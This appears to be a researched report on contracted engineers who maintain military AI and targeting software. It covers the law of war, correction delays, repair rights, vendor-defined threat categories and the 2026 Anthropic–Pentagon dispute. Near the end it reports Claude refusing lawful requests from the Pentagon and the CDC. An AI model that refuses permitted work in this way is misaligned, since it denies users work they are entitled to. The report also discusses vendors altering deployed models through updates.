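Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of Additional Protocol I. Working beside soldiers does not count as taking a direct part. Guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009 sets out three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
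- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side against another.

The guidance is influential but not binding, and the United States has not adopted it as its own test.

Routine server repairs and retraining a model for general use over the coming months would not normally meet the second condition. But an engineer who lowers a threshold during an attack so that the software picks up a particular vehicle, or who labels a target for a strike minutes away, has probably taken a direct part in the fighting. One who presses fire clearly has. People can take a direct part from far away, as an analyst in Florida can in fighting in Afghanistan, and fixing a printer does not count even a mile from the front.

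In 2008 Lieutenant Colonel Duane Thompson, an Air Force lawyer, wrote that people who relay target identifications for an imminent mission "should be uniformed military". He thought letting civilians pass targeting information directly to pilots would violate the law of war. By his standard, the chat arrangement at Uruzgan was unlawful, however good the screener's reports were. Many other lawyers hold that the law of war does not itself forbid civilians to take part in hostilities. Civilians who do so lose their protection from attack while they are taking part, and an enemy who captures them may prosecute them for acts that a soldier could lawfully commit.

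An engineer who keeps his civilian protection may still die in a lawful attack. The enemy can strike a headquarters as a military target and need only weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. Under the Pentagon's instruction, contractors formally authorised to accompany the force are entitled to prisoner-of-war status if captured in an international armed conflict.

This is awkward for forward-deployed engineers. One who does routine maintenance in the morning and adjusts software for a particular strike in the afternoon may lose his protection for the afternoon and regain it in the evening. A commander can reduce the problem by having a soldier make any change meant for a specific attack, after the engineer has explained how.

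### Supervisors who cannot judge the work

Having a soldier make the change protects the commander only if the soldier understands it. In Microsoft's maintenance of Pentagon cloud systems, the people entering changes often did not understand them. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relies on engineers in countries including India and China. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had got round this restriction by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for foreign engineers.

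An engineer might tell the escort that he needed to update a firewall or install a bug fix. The escort then pasted the engineer's commands into the government's system. ProPublica found that the escorts did not necessarily have the expertise to spot a problem. A command that opens a gap in a firewall can look much like one that closes it, and an escort who cannot tell them apart does not know what a change does, even though he knows who asked for it and when.

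It is unclear how much the Pentagon knew. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft had devised the escort system to satisfy defence officials worried about the company's foreign staff, and that the system then escaped officials' notice for about a decade. Both claims could be true if the officials who wanted safeguards never learned which engineers the escorts were supervising, or if they left their posts and their successors did not ask.

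The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded that foreign engineers should never maintain or access the department's systems. Microsoft announced in July that it would stop using engineers in China for this work. Dudley's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025) reported that by the end of August the Pentagon had begun investigating whether the practice had compromised national security. The Pentagon then banned technology vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether it would continue to use escorts.

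The ban removes one reason to distrust the engineers, but it does not help the supervisors understand the work. An American engineer can still make a mistake that his escort would miss. The same problem can arise with targeting software if the contracting officer's representative knows how to check invoices and attendance but not a retrained model. She may also have little time for any of these checks. Jerome Traughber, a former Air Force programme manager, told the Bureau that contracting officers and their counterparts in military units were overwhelmed during the surge in Afghanistan, when they had thousands of contracts to oversee.

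A supervisor without technical training can run some useful checks. She could keep a set of 200 images that the company has never seen, including palm trees and ambulances, and run them through the model before and after each update. If the new version misses 30 people whom the old one found, she can reject it without reading any code. These checks would not catch malicious code set to activate a month later, so someone independent of the company would still have to inspect the software.

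### Engineers in uniform

Armed forces can avoid some of these problems by using engineers who are themselves military personnel. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, including Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. In December 2025 it announced a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning.

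The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could give technical careers a more permanent place in the military. The Pentagon had until 4 December to direct the services on robotics careers, according to Vincent, and it plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own budget line and dedicated career fields, according to National Law Review. The president can establish a command himself, but letting it control budgets and buy equipment, as Special Operations Command can, may require legislation.

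| | Skill | Obedience | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted engineer | Often knows the product best | Works to the contract and can quit | May stay for years, or leave when the contract ends |
| Uniformed engineer | Knows the mission; needs time and access to learn the product | Must obey lawful orders, including under fire | Usually moves to another post after a few years |
| Reserve executive | Knows the industry; may not know the unit's system | Subject to orders while on duty | Serves part-time and keeps a civilian job |

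Rotation makes it hard for uniformed specialists to build and use expertise. One contracted analyst told the Bureau that by the time an airman became competent at analysing video, the Air Force usually moved him elsewhere. When the contract work at the Florida command passed from SAIC to MacAulay-Brown in 2011 and to Zel Technologies in 2015, analysts often stayed on by moving to the new company. The analyst had an interest in praising contractors, but his complaint concerns a personnel policy that the Pentagon could change. A dedicated career field could keep a sergeant on one system for six years instead of two.

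Obedience also has drawbacks. A contracted engineer can tell a commander that an untested update is unsafe and wait for the contracting officer. A captain can raise the same objection but may still have to install the update if the order is lawful. But she can work through the night without a change order, and she can make changes for a particular attack without the legal difficulty a civilian faces, because she is already a combatant. The enemy may also target her when she is not working on an attack.

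Reserve executives are better suited to advising on what to buy or whom to recruit than to making urgent repairs to a classifier. Their civilian jobs can also make their advice less independent. An officer who doubts what Palantir's engineer has told her about the Maven Smart System would gain little from a second opinion from Palantir's chief technology officer, even if he gave it as a reserve officer.

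Military rank also does not give an engineer access to the software. An officer can order an engineer who is a captain to retrain a model by morning, but the captain can't do it if the company has kept the weights and training data.

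## How contracted engineers speed up or slow down control

During an American-led exercise in Morocco in May 2026, staff using a Palantir platform at an operations centre in Agadir approved a target hundreds of miles away and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero's staff took three minutes to make a decision that, he said in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier.

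Those three minutes cover turning information on a screen into an order. If the software had labelled a tractor as a rocket launcher, the staff could have ordered a strike on it just as quickly, and Leonguerrero's figure does not measure how long correcting the label would take. More than a dozen companies were at the exercise to show their products and hear from soldiers, so a complaint could probably reach an engineer quickly. But the companies were also competing for contracts, and CBS does not report how long corrections took.

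Most published figures on military AI measure this kind of speed. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", according to NDTV. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that his "small team" of specialists had used AI to get top-secret intelligence into cockpits over Iran in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) reports the claim but not whether any of the team were contractors.

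A slow correction does more harm when staff make decisions faster. Suppose a fault takes 20 hours to correct. Staff who need two and a half hours for each decision could make eight in that time, while staff who need three minutes could make 400. No headquarters makes decisions back to back for 20 hours, but a faster one will rely on the faulty software more often before anyone fixes it.

### The steps of a correction

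A correction usually has seven steps, and a contracted engineer can help or cause delay at most of them:

1. **Notice.** An operator or analyst sees that something is wrong. An engineer who has watched the system at other units may recognise a fault that a new crew takes for normal behaviour.
2. **Report.** The operator saves an example and passes it on. An engineer in the room can look at the screen. One in another country gets a description, and recordings only if security rules let them leave the base.
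3. **Diagnose.** Someone with access to the settings, data and code looks for the cause. The company's engineer is often quickest because he knows the product, but if several companies supplied the software, he may see only his own company's part.
4. **Change.** A uniformed engineer can often alter a setting. The company usually has to rewrite code or retrain a model, and the contracting officer may first have to change the contract.
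5. **Retest.** Company staff, government testers or both check the new version. A company that tests its own repair can work fast but has an interest in the result.
6. **Approve.** A government official accepts the new version, and the commander decides whether her unit will use it. The company has no authority here, but it can hold up the decision by sending incomplete test records.
7. **Install.** A field service representative or uniformed engineer loads the new version, which may mean shutting the system down.

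Project Maven's one-day retraining in 2018 suggests that a remote company can work quickly if someone has already arranged how it will receive reports and send back new versions.

### Five false alarms an hour

In an invented example, an air base has a drone-defence system that, in automatic mode, fires at anything its classifier identifies as a drone. One evening, migrating birds start to cause five false alarms an hour. The number of false alarms before a response takes effect is five times the number of hours the response takes. If it takes two minutes, the number is 5 × 2/60, or about 0.2.

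| Response | Who carries it out | Time | False alarms meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the system fire only with a person's approval | Commander | 2 minutes | 0.2 |
| Raise the confidence threshold | Uniformed engineer | 40 minutes | 3 |
| Retrain the model at the base | Contracted engineer on site | 20 hours | 100 |
| Retrain the model elsewhere | Company's remote engineers | 4 days | 480 |

The quick responses do not repair the classifier. After the commander restricts the mode, the system still reports birds as drones, and a person has to judge each alarm, perhaps too slowly when a real drone arrives. A higher threshold prevents some false alarms from birds but may also make the system miss real drones. Only retraining might teach the model to tell birds from drones.

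A sensible commander would therefore use the quick responses first and also ask for retraining. Suppose the higher threshold reduces the false alarms to two an hour. Her crew would then deal with about 42 false alarms before an engineer on site finished retraining, or about 194 if they had to wait for the remote company. At two minutes each, checking them would take about an hour and a half with the engineer on site, or six and a half hours with the remote company.

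The engineer on site saves the crew some tedious work, but the commander stopped the automatic firing within two minutes without his help. If she could not restrict the automatic mode, his presence would matter much more, because the system might fire at birds or friendly aircraft 380 more times before the remote company delivered a new version.

The 20 hours and the four days might break down as follows, counted from the moment the crew notices the problem:

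| Step | Engineer on site (hours) | Remote company (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.5 | 14 |
| Diagnose | 2.5 | 30 |
| Change: label images and retrain | 9 | 9 |
| Retest | 5 | 5 |
| Approve | 2 | 14 |
| Install | 1 | 24 |
| **Total** | **20** | **96** |

These figures assume that the company's engineers work equally fast in both places. The remote engineers lose 76 hours because they read the report the next morning, ask for more recordings, wait for an official to approve the new version and then wait for the next scheduled transfer to the base's classified network. A night shift at the company and a standing arrangement for transfers could save much of that time without sending anyone to the base. An engineer on site without a computer powerful enough to retrain the model would also have to send the job back to the company and wait.

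### Engineers beside the operators

U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for American forces worldwide, seated data scientists and engineers on its operations floor for the first time when the Iran war began in February 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that they had worked in another building and received requests by email. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told operators to bring problems to the engineers and gave the engineers 24 hours to produce a first working version.

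They built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, by Samuelson's count. One picked out State Department cables that might affect the command's flights, such as those about overflight restrictions. Another summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that he said used to occupy four or five people for hours. About half of the tools are still in use, according to The Vanguard USA, which found no independent confirmation of the numbers. The rest may have failed or may no longer be needed.

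The engineers came from the command's own analysis centre, and public accounts do not give the number of contractors among them, if there were any. They built everything inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, so they could repair an app themselves but might need Palantir's help if the platform failed. More than 100,000 people use the platform (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so a serious fault could leave many units waiting for Palantir's engineers.

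Samuelson's team revised its tools after hearing from the operators, which suggests that small corrections were also quick, but he gave no figures for them. An app that summarises late flights is also easier to correct than a targeting model, because a logistics officer can check the summary against the flight schedule and engineers can often fix the app without retraining a model.

The 101st Airborne Division's case is similar. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, took his team to a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, to build an AI agent with the division's cyber officers. The agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks by itself, cut one of their workflows from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. Hetrick urged companies to work directly with military users too. But the 85 hours saved were routine work. If the agent starts making mistakes, the division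 will need to know how long it takes to bring in Hetrick's team or a trained replacement.

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes private developers in Ukraine who work near front-line units and send out software updates under fire. Small companies, volunteer engineers and uniformed operators act as a single system, so contractors are hard to distinguish from soldiers. Brave1, a Ukrainian programme, moves civilian technology such as drones and AI vision systems into combat within weeks. German contractors also send updates directly to the war zone in response to combat feedback.

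Ruzic does not give a measured time from first complaint to working repair in Ukraine, but he argues that the Pentagon should measure a similar interval, the "mean time to field iteration", alongside accuracy and reliability. He doubts that other countries could copy the whole Ukrainian system in peacetime, because a war for survival makes people accept personal risks and loose regulation that they would otherwise refuse. Other countries could still adopt parts of it, including engineers embedded with units.

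Ruzic's account of Russia shows that direct contact between makers and users also has drawbacks. ZALA, which makes the Lancet attack drone, answers operators' complaints within weeks and skips formal certification. Ruzic writes that the drones are less reliable as a result, and that their targeting algorithms get little meaningful human review.

A force can also have its own military personnel do this work. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands the Israeli military's software unit, Matzpen, told The Jerusalem Post that one of the unit's systems handled all the planning for Israel's attacks on Iran. An Israeli commander can presumably have such a unit ordered to drop other work and repair a fault. The commander then doesn't have to wait for a contract change, but the unit still needs time to find the cause and test the repair.

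### When the connection fails

A remote engineer depends on a link that an enemy may jam or destroy. In 1991 the corrected Patriot software travelled by transport aircraft and reached Dhahran a day after the Scud struck. Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish company Scaleout, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that his company's systems keep running the last approved model when they lose contact. The drone defence therefore continues to work, but with a classifier that still mistakes birds for drones.

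Scaleout proposes retraining the model near the front, on a computer on the ground. Software picks out the recordings most likely to improve the model, and a person labels them. The computer then retrains the model and tests it against a benchmark. Until an operator approves the new version, it can run in "shadow mode", in which it processes the same live data as the old one but controls nothing. Hellander has a product to sell, but arithmetic supports his point about moving data. Over a link that carries one megabit per second, sending 50 gigabytes of video to the company would take more than four and a half days. Sending back a retrained model of 200 megabytes would take under half an hour.

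If two bases retrain their models separately, one may train its model on gulls and the other on kites. Both crews would call the system by the same name, although a warning about one version's faults might not apply to the other. Hellander wants a record of which model ran on each platform, what produced it and who approved it. A commander who takes over a base would need that record as much as the engineer does.

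Troops also need current data to correct anything. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) describes a pilot programme in the Pacific to get data and AI tools to distant units, and says that forces have already used some of the programme's methods in the Iran war.

### Repair rights and technical data

An engineer at the base cannot retrain a model if the company has kept it locked. The best public figures on this sort of delay come from hardware. General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps's second-ranking officer, told a Senate panel in June 2026 that repairing a control panel in an armoured amphibious vehicle takes about eight months through a contract, although a trained Marine could do the work in about four hours, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026).

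Even then, Gering expected the whole repair to take up to a month, presumably because the Marine would have to wait for the part. Marines also made an antenna mast in 10 hours for $10, while the manufacturer's replacement could cost more than $5,600 and take over seven months. Gering was answering questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject, so these are probably some of the worst examples.

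To retrain a classifier, a uniformed engineer needs the model weights, the program that trains them, the original labelled training images, and a set of test images. If she has only the weights, she can train the model on new pictures of birds, but it may get worse at recognising drones. Without the original images, she would find this hard to prevent or even detect.

In June the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment that would give the Pentagon "government-purpose rights" by default in technical data, software and software documentation under future contracts. Such rights generally let the government modify the material and share it with another company for government work. A company that wanted tighter restrictions would have to list each item and show that it had paid for the development itself, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal,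 industry pushes back* (2026). A company might still argue that its training images fall outside the categories the amendment names.

The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, objected that companies would have to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon. He expected fewer innovative suppliers and higher prices. Representative Sara Jacobs replied that the government would pay a fair price, and said GAO had looked for cases of the government compromising a contractor's intellectual property and found none. Rogers's objection is stronger for AI than for antenna masts, because a model's weights can be most of what a company has to sell, and a company with many civilian customers can do without the Pentagon's business.

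Industry lobbyists defeated a similar proposal in 2025. Both chambers included repair provisions in their bills for fiscal 2027, but Rogers has cast doubt on whether the final law will include them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

The Army has tried to get companies to open their systems voluntarily. In May 2026 it gathered more than 600 people from over 50 companies for Operation Jailbreak, a month-long effort to connect radars, cameras and weapons that could not exchange data. DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) reports that the Army let in engineers but no business developers. To take part, each company had to expose its interfaces (the channels its software uses to exchange data with other programs) to the Army and to competitors.

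By 28 May the Army had sent "a couple of patches" to forces in the Middle East, including updates for the software that links drone defences, according to MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First ‘Jailbroken’ Defense Systems to CENTCOM*. The Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas* reports that the Army's secretary, Dan Driscoll, said the Army was "failing" if it could not get many such improvements to troops within 30 days. The company engineers helped solve a problem that their employers' closed interfaces had caused. Thirty days may be fast for connecting old radars to new weapons, but the hypothetical air base would have 3,600 false alarms in that time.

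### Retesting

Skipping the retest is the quickest way to shorten a correction, but a repaired model can fail in new ways. Retraining the toy palm-tree classifier, for example, made it miss people standing still. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires such tests, but Scharre (2023) noticed that the current text is softer than the old one, which required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended. They now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

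A new classifier for a gun that fires by itself would need these tests. Software outside the directive, such as a tool that only suggests targets, may be retested more or less thoroughly depending on other rules, the contract and the people in charge.

In the bird example, skipping the five-hour retest would spare the crew at most 25 false alarms, which they can check by hand in under an hour with the system in restricted mode. A new version that is worse at detecting real drones could get people killed. The Washington Examiner reports that six American service members died in an Iranian drone strike on Kuwait early in the war. So the commander has good reason to wait for the test as long as she can keep the restricted mode on.

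Testers can save time by automating tests. Suppose they have 3,000 recorded clips of ten seconds each. One computer would take over eight hours to play them at normal speed, and ten computers would take 50 minutes. Flying 3,000 real drones past the base at six an hour would take 500 hours. Testers can't use the recordings to check whether the gun still points where it should, so they would need some live trials after a change that affects aiming.

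The U.S. Navy credits automated tests and simulated versions of its systems with speeding up software updates during the Iran war. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson describes how his office found a gap in ships' defences against drones and sent a new capability to ships already at sea. He says this did not compromise safety or performance standards, but does not say how long it took or how much of the work contractors did.

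Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon is also trying to shorten its approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Crews may then get new systems before anyone has much experience of what triggers their false alarms.

### AI coding tools

A unit with an AI coding tool might write some repairs itself instead of waiting for the company. The Pentagon's software rules of September 2026 encourage this, but they treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) reports that people must review this code for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety problems, and that it must pass the same types of security tests as code written by hand. Development teams must also record the models and significant datasets they used.

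A uniformed engineer may not be able to use the best available tool to fix a fault. According to MeriTalk, the rules forbid her to enter non-public code into an AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. At a base with no approved tool on its classified network, she would have to write the fix by hand or ask the company.

AI tools help most with small programs the unit owns, such as a data feed, a display or one of Transportation Command's apps. An engineer who sits with the operators may be able to correct these in minutes. The tools help much less with the classifier that mistakes birds for drones, because the fault is not in its code. If an AI tool halved the nine hours of labelling and retraining, the engineer on site would finish in 15.5 hours instead of 20, and the remote company in 91.5 instead of 96. The remote company would still spend most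 of that time waiting. The tool also cannot supply weights that the company has withheld.

Reviewing code can also take longer than writing it. If a tool produces 600 lines in five minutes and a careful engineer can check 200 lines an hour, the review takes three hours. A unit with nobody able to do this is much like Microsoft's digital escorts, who entered commands they could not judge. It could ask a contractor to review the code, but would then depend on a company again, as it may already do for the coding tool.

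The rules do direct the department's organisations to share code they have developed, so one base's repair to a data feed could save another base the work. The second base would still have to check that the repair works with its own sensors.

Someone also has to maintain what a unit builds. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC civilian supports Soldiers through smarter tech solutions* describes an app called MAPA. The Army Software Factory, a military programming unit, had to stop working on the app by a fixed date. An Army civilian named Montgomery joined late and helped take it over, and it now has about 86,000 active users. The agent that Hetrick's team built at Fort Campbell will also need people to take it over when its makers move to other posts.

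## Who can change, restrict or switch off the system

An army that takes over an app from its makers can rewrite or delete it. When it buys a company's product instead, the company may keep some of that power after the product is deployed. The table gives examples for a hypothetical targeting tool.

| Power | What the company might do | What the commander would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Defining categories | Count any truck parked near a rocket launcher as a "threat" | More threats on the map, and no reason given |
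| Altering by update | Install a model that recognises new tanks better and old ones worse | Perhaps nothing until the tool misses an old tank |
| Restricting uses | Forbid some uses in the contract, or train the model to refuse them | A refusal on the screen, or a warning from her lawyer |
| Withdrawing | Close the account or shut down the server | The tool stops, and she may not know why |

A company can hold one of these powers without the others. If the force runs its own copy of the tool, the company may still own the definitions inside it but be unable to switch it off.

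### Who defines "threat" and "readiness"

Software that combines data from many sources needs a set of concepts and rules that define what the data mean, which programmers call an ontology. Suppose a battalion has ammunition for two days and 50 vehicles, of which 40 work. One program calls a unit ready if 75 per cent of its vehicles work. Another requires 85 per cent, and a third requires three days of ammunition. The first program shows the battalion as ready, and the other two show it as unready. If the company behind the second program lowers its requirement to 80 per cent, that program will also show the battalion as ready, even though nobody has repaired a vehicle.

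David Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that companies own the definitions of "threat", "readiness" and "escalation" in American command platforms and can change them without notice. The engineers who write these definitions often lack operational or regional expertise. Once the software flags a threat, its categories enter briefings, and officers debate their options within those categories.

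In Kamien's main example, a company has fitted the threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" to one enemy in one region. When a different enemy moves its forces, an experienced analyst recognises preparation for an attack and would rate the situation amber, but the software shows green. She cannot show her commander which assumption is wrong because the rules are proprietary. Kamien also warns that an AI coding assistant might merge two thresholds while tidying up a program, even though their labels have a meaning in military doctrine.

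Kamien runs Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in the outcome of defence contracts. He documents no case where a changed definition misled a commander. His claim that few senior leaders have seen an ontology rests on his own experience. Vendor ownership isn't inevitable, since the crew of an Aegis ship can write its own rules for what counts as a threat.

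Open standards do not always solve the problem Kamien raises. American law requires major weapons programmes to use modular designs with open interfaces, so that the government can replace one company's part with another's. If the interface passes on the number of working vehicles, a headquarters can apply its own definition of readiness. But an interface can meet the standard and pass on only the word "ready". Kamien is right that the standard then covers how two programs exchange the word, while the companies decide what it means.

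Another reply is that a board approves changes to each programme's software. A competent board would stop a company from quietly changing 85 per cent to 80, which weakens Kamien's claim that nobody governs these definitions. He answers that a board usually covers a single platform, so nobody is responsible when three programmes define readiness in three ways. Congress has given the Pentagon's chief data officer the job of setting common definitions, but Kamien writes that this work has not yet reached the command platforms that most need it.

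He proposes a joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars. It would approve definitions and thresholds and keep a log of changes so that anyone could review and reverse them. He also wants records to expire. If a database lists a building as a military facility, the entry should show when somebody last checked and when they must check again, because the building may since have become a school.

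A commander cannot set up such a board, but she can ask for the rule and the numbers behind any label that triggers action in her headquarters. If the company refuses, she at least knows which labels her analysts should check for themselves.

### Writing a commander's intent into software

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, want to translate a commander's intent into constraints and weights before an operation, so that it shapes all of the software's choices. They argue that approving a strike at the last moment comes too late, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, and that approving every earlier step would be too slow.

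The model borrows from signal processing. A(ƒ) represents the system's behaviour, separated into parts by how quickly they change. The purpose of a mission changes slowly, while reactions to enemy fire change fast. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens some parts and dampens others, and the result, S(ƒ), is what the system actually does. The proposal is closer to a metaphor than a design, because it includes no test and no method for measuring the "frequency" of a decision.

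The weights themselves are a familiar idea, and a simpler formula shows what is at stake. Suppose a commander says that she wants to stop an armoured column and keep civilian harm low. An engineer makes the software score each option as

score = military value − w × expected civilian casualties

| Option | Military value | Expected civilian casualties | Score if w = 10 | Score if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
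| Strike at the crossroads | 60 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Strike at the ford | 40 | 0.5 | 35 | 30 |

The software recommends striking the crossroads first if the weight on civilian harm is 10 and the ford first if it is 20, with the change at about 13.3. The instruction "keep civilian harm low" is compatible with both weights, so whoever enters the number decides which strike the software recommends first.

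Annett and Giordano write that command authority would come to include configuring such constraints, but they do not specify who would translate the commander's intent into weights. A company's engineer knows what each weight does but not what the commander would give up to save the bridge or spare the village. The commander knows, but probably can't express it as a number. A staff officer and a uniformed engineer could work out the weights by showing her 20 pairs of options and comparing her choices with the software's. If the choices differ on five pairs, the weights do not yet represent her intent.

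The company could still undo this work by accident. If an update doubles the software's estimates of civilian casualties, a weight of 10 gives the crossroads a score of 20 and the ford 30, and the software recommends a different strike although nobody has changed the weight.

### Changes that arrive by update

A company can install a software update itself over a network, or it can give the update to the government, whose staff test and install it. In the second case, the company cannot change a fielded system overnight, but it still decides what the next version contains.

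That difference mattered in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon first justified treating Anthropic as a security risk partly by claiming that the company had backdoor access to its deployed models. By August the government had backed away from that claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access once Claude is running in a national security system. A month later, an appeals court in Washington accepted a different concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

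A company that can't access a deployed model can still train a new restriction into the next one. The government can protect itself by testing the new model before installing it and refusing it if it is worse, but this works only if the testers try the tasks that matter to the units that will use it.

With a record of model versions, like the one Hellander wants, an officer in the field could see when her software had changed. But the Army's experience with its own command software suggests she can't take such records for granted.

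### What the Army could not see

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the Army's new battlefield command platform. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an official who authorises Army software, signed an internal memo on an early prototype. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), he wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Particle News' *Army memo calls NGC2 prototype very high risk* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log users' activity, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access.

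The Army replied that it had mitigated the risks, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. Anduril, which led the prototype, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

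Palantir's answer may be accurate, but it doesn't cover the other companies' applications, and a platform with no known vulnerabilities can still lack a record of what its users do. The Army's answer is more reassuring, because an early prototype is the right place to find such faults and an Army official found these. The memo is therefore poor evidence about NGC2 today, but it shows that a force can build its command software around a contractor's product before it can see who is using that product and for what.

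In June 2026 the Army committed itself further by putting Anduril in charge of the platform's common data layer, in partnership with Palantir, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that the Army was excluding companies that did not meet its security requirements. If a commander's map changes unexpectedly, she may now have to rule out dozens of possible causes, and without a log she would have to ask the companies one at a time.

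### Restricting uses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can restrict the use of its model by contract, by blocking certain requests with a filter, or by training the model to refuse them. The commercial version of Claude has all three restrictions. Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon began using in March 2025, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

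That policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

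Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused and was designated a supply chain risk.

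The Pentagon also argued that commanders could not be sure Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the court record in Washington describes the model refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. According to the article, a disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad increased the department's concern, but this claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement about particular operations.

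Trained refusals affect an officer more directly than a contractual ban. Under a ban on autonomous warfare, she could still use a model to summarise an intercepted message, but the model would refuse if it misclassified the request as harmful. The developer may not intend such refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this, and that nothing in the record suggested malice or negligence.

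The two courts reached opposite results under different laws:

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Procurement law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Main question | Might an adversary sabotage or maliciously subvert the system? | Might the company manipulate the system, whatever its motive? |
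| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No, a response to its refusal of contract terms |

The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in San Francisco, because the law before it did not require a bad motive. The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or operating a system. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection has practical force because nearly all software suppliers limit what their products do, and the law could cover almost any of them if openly restricting a product counts as manipulating it.

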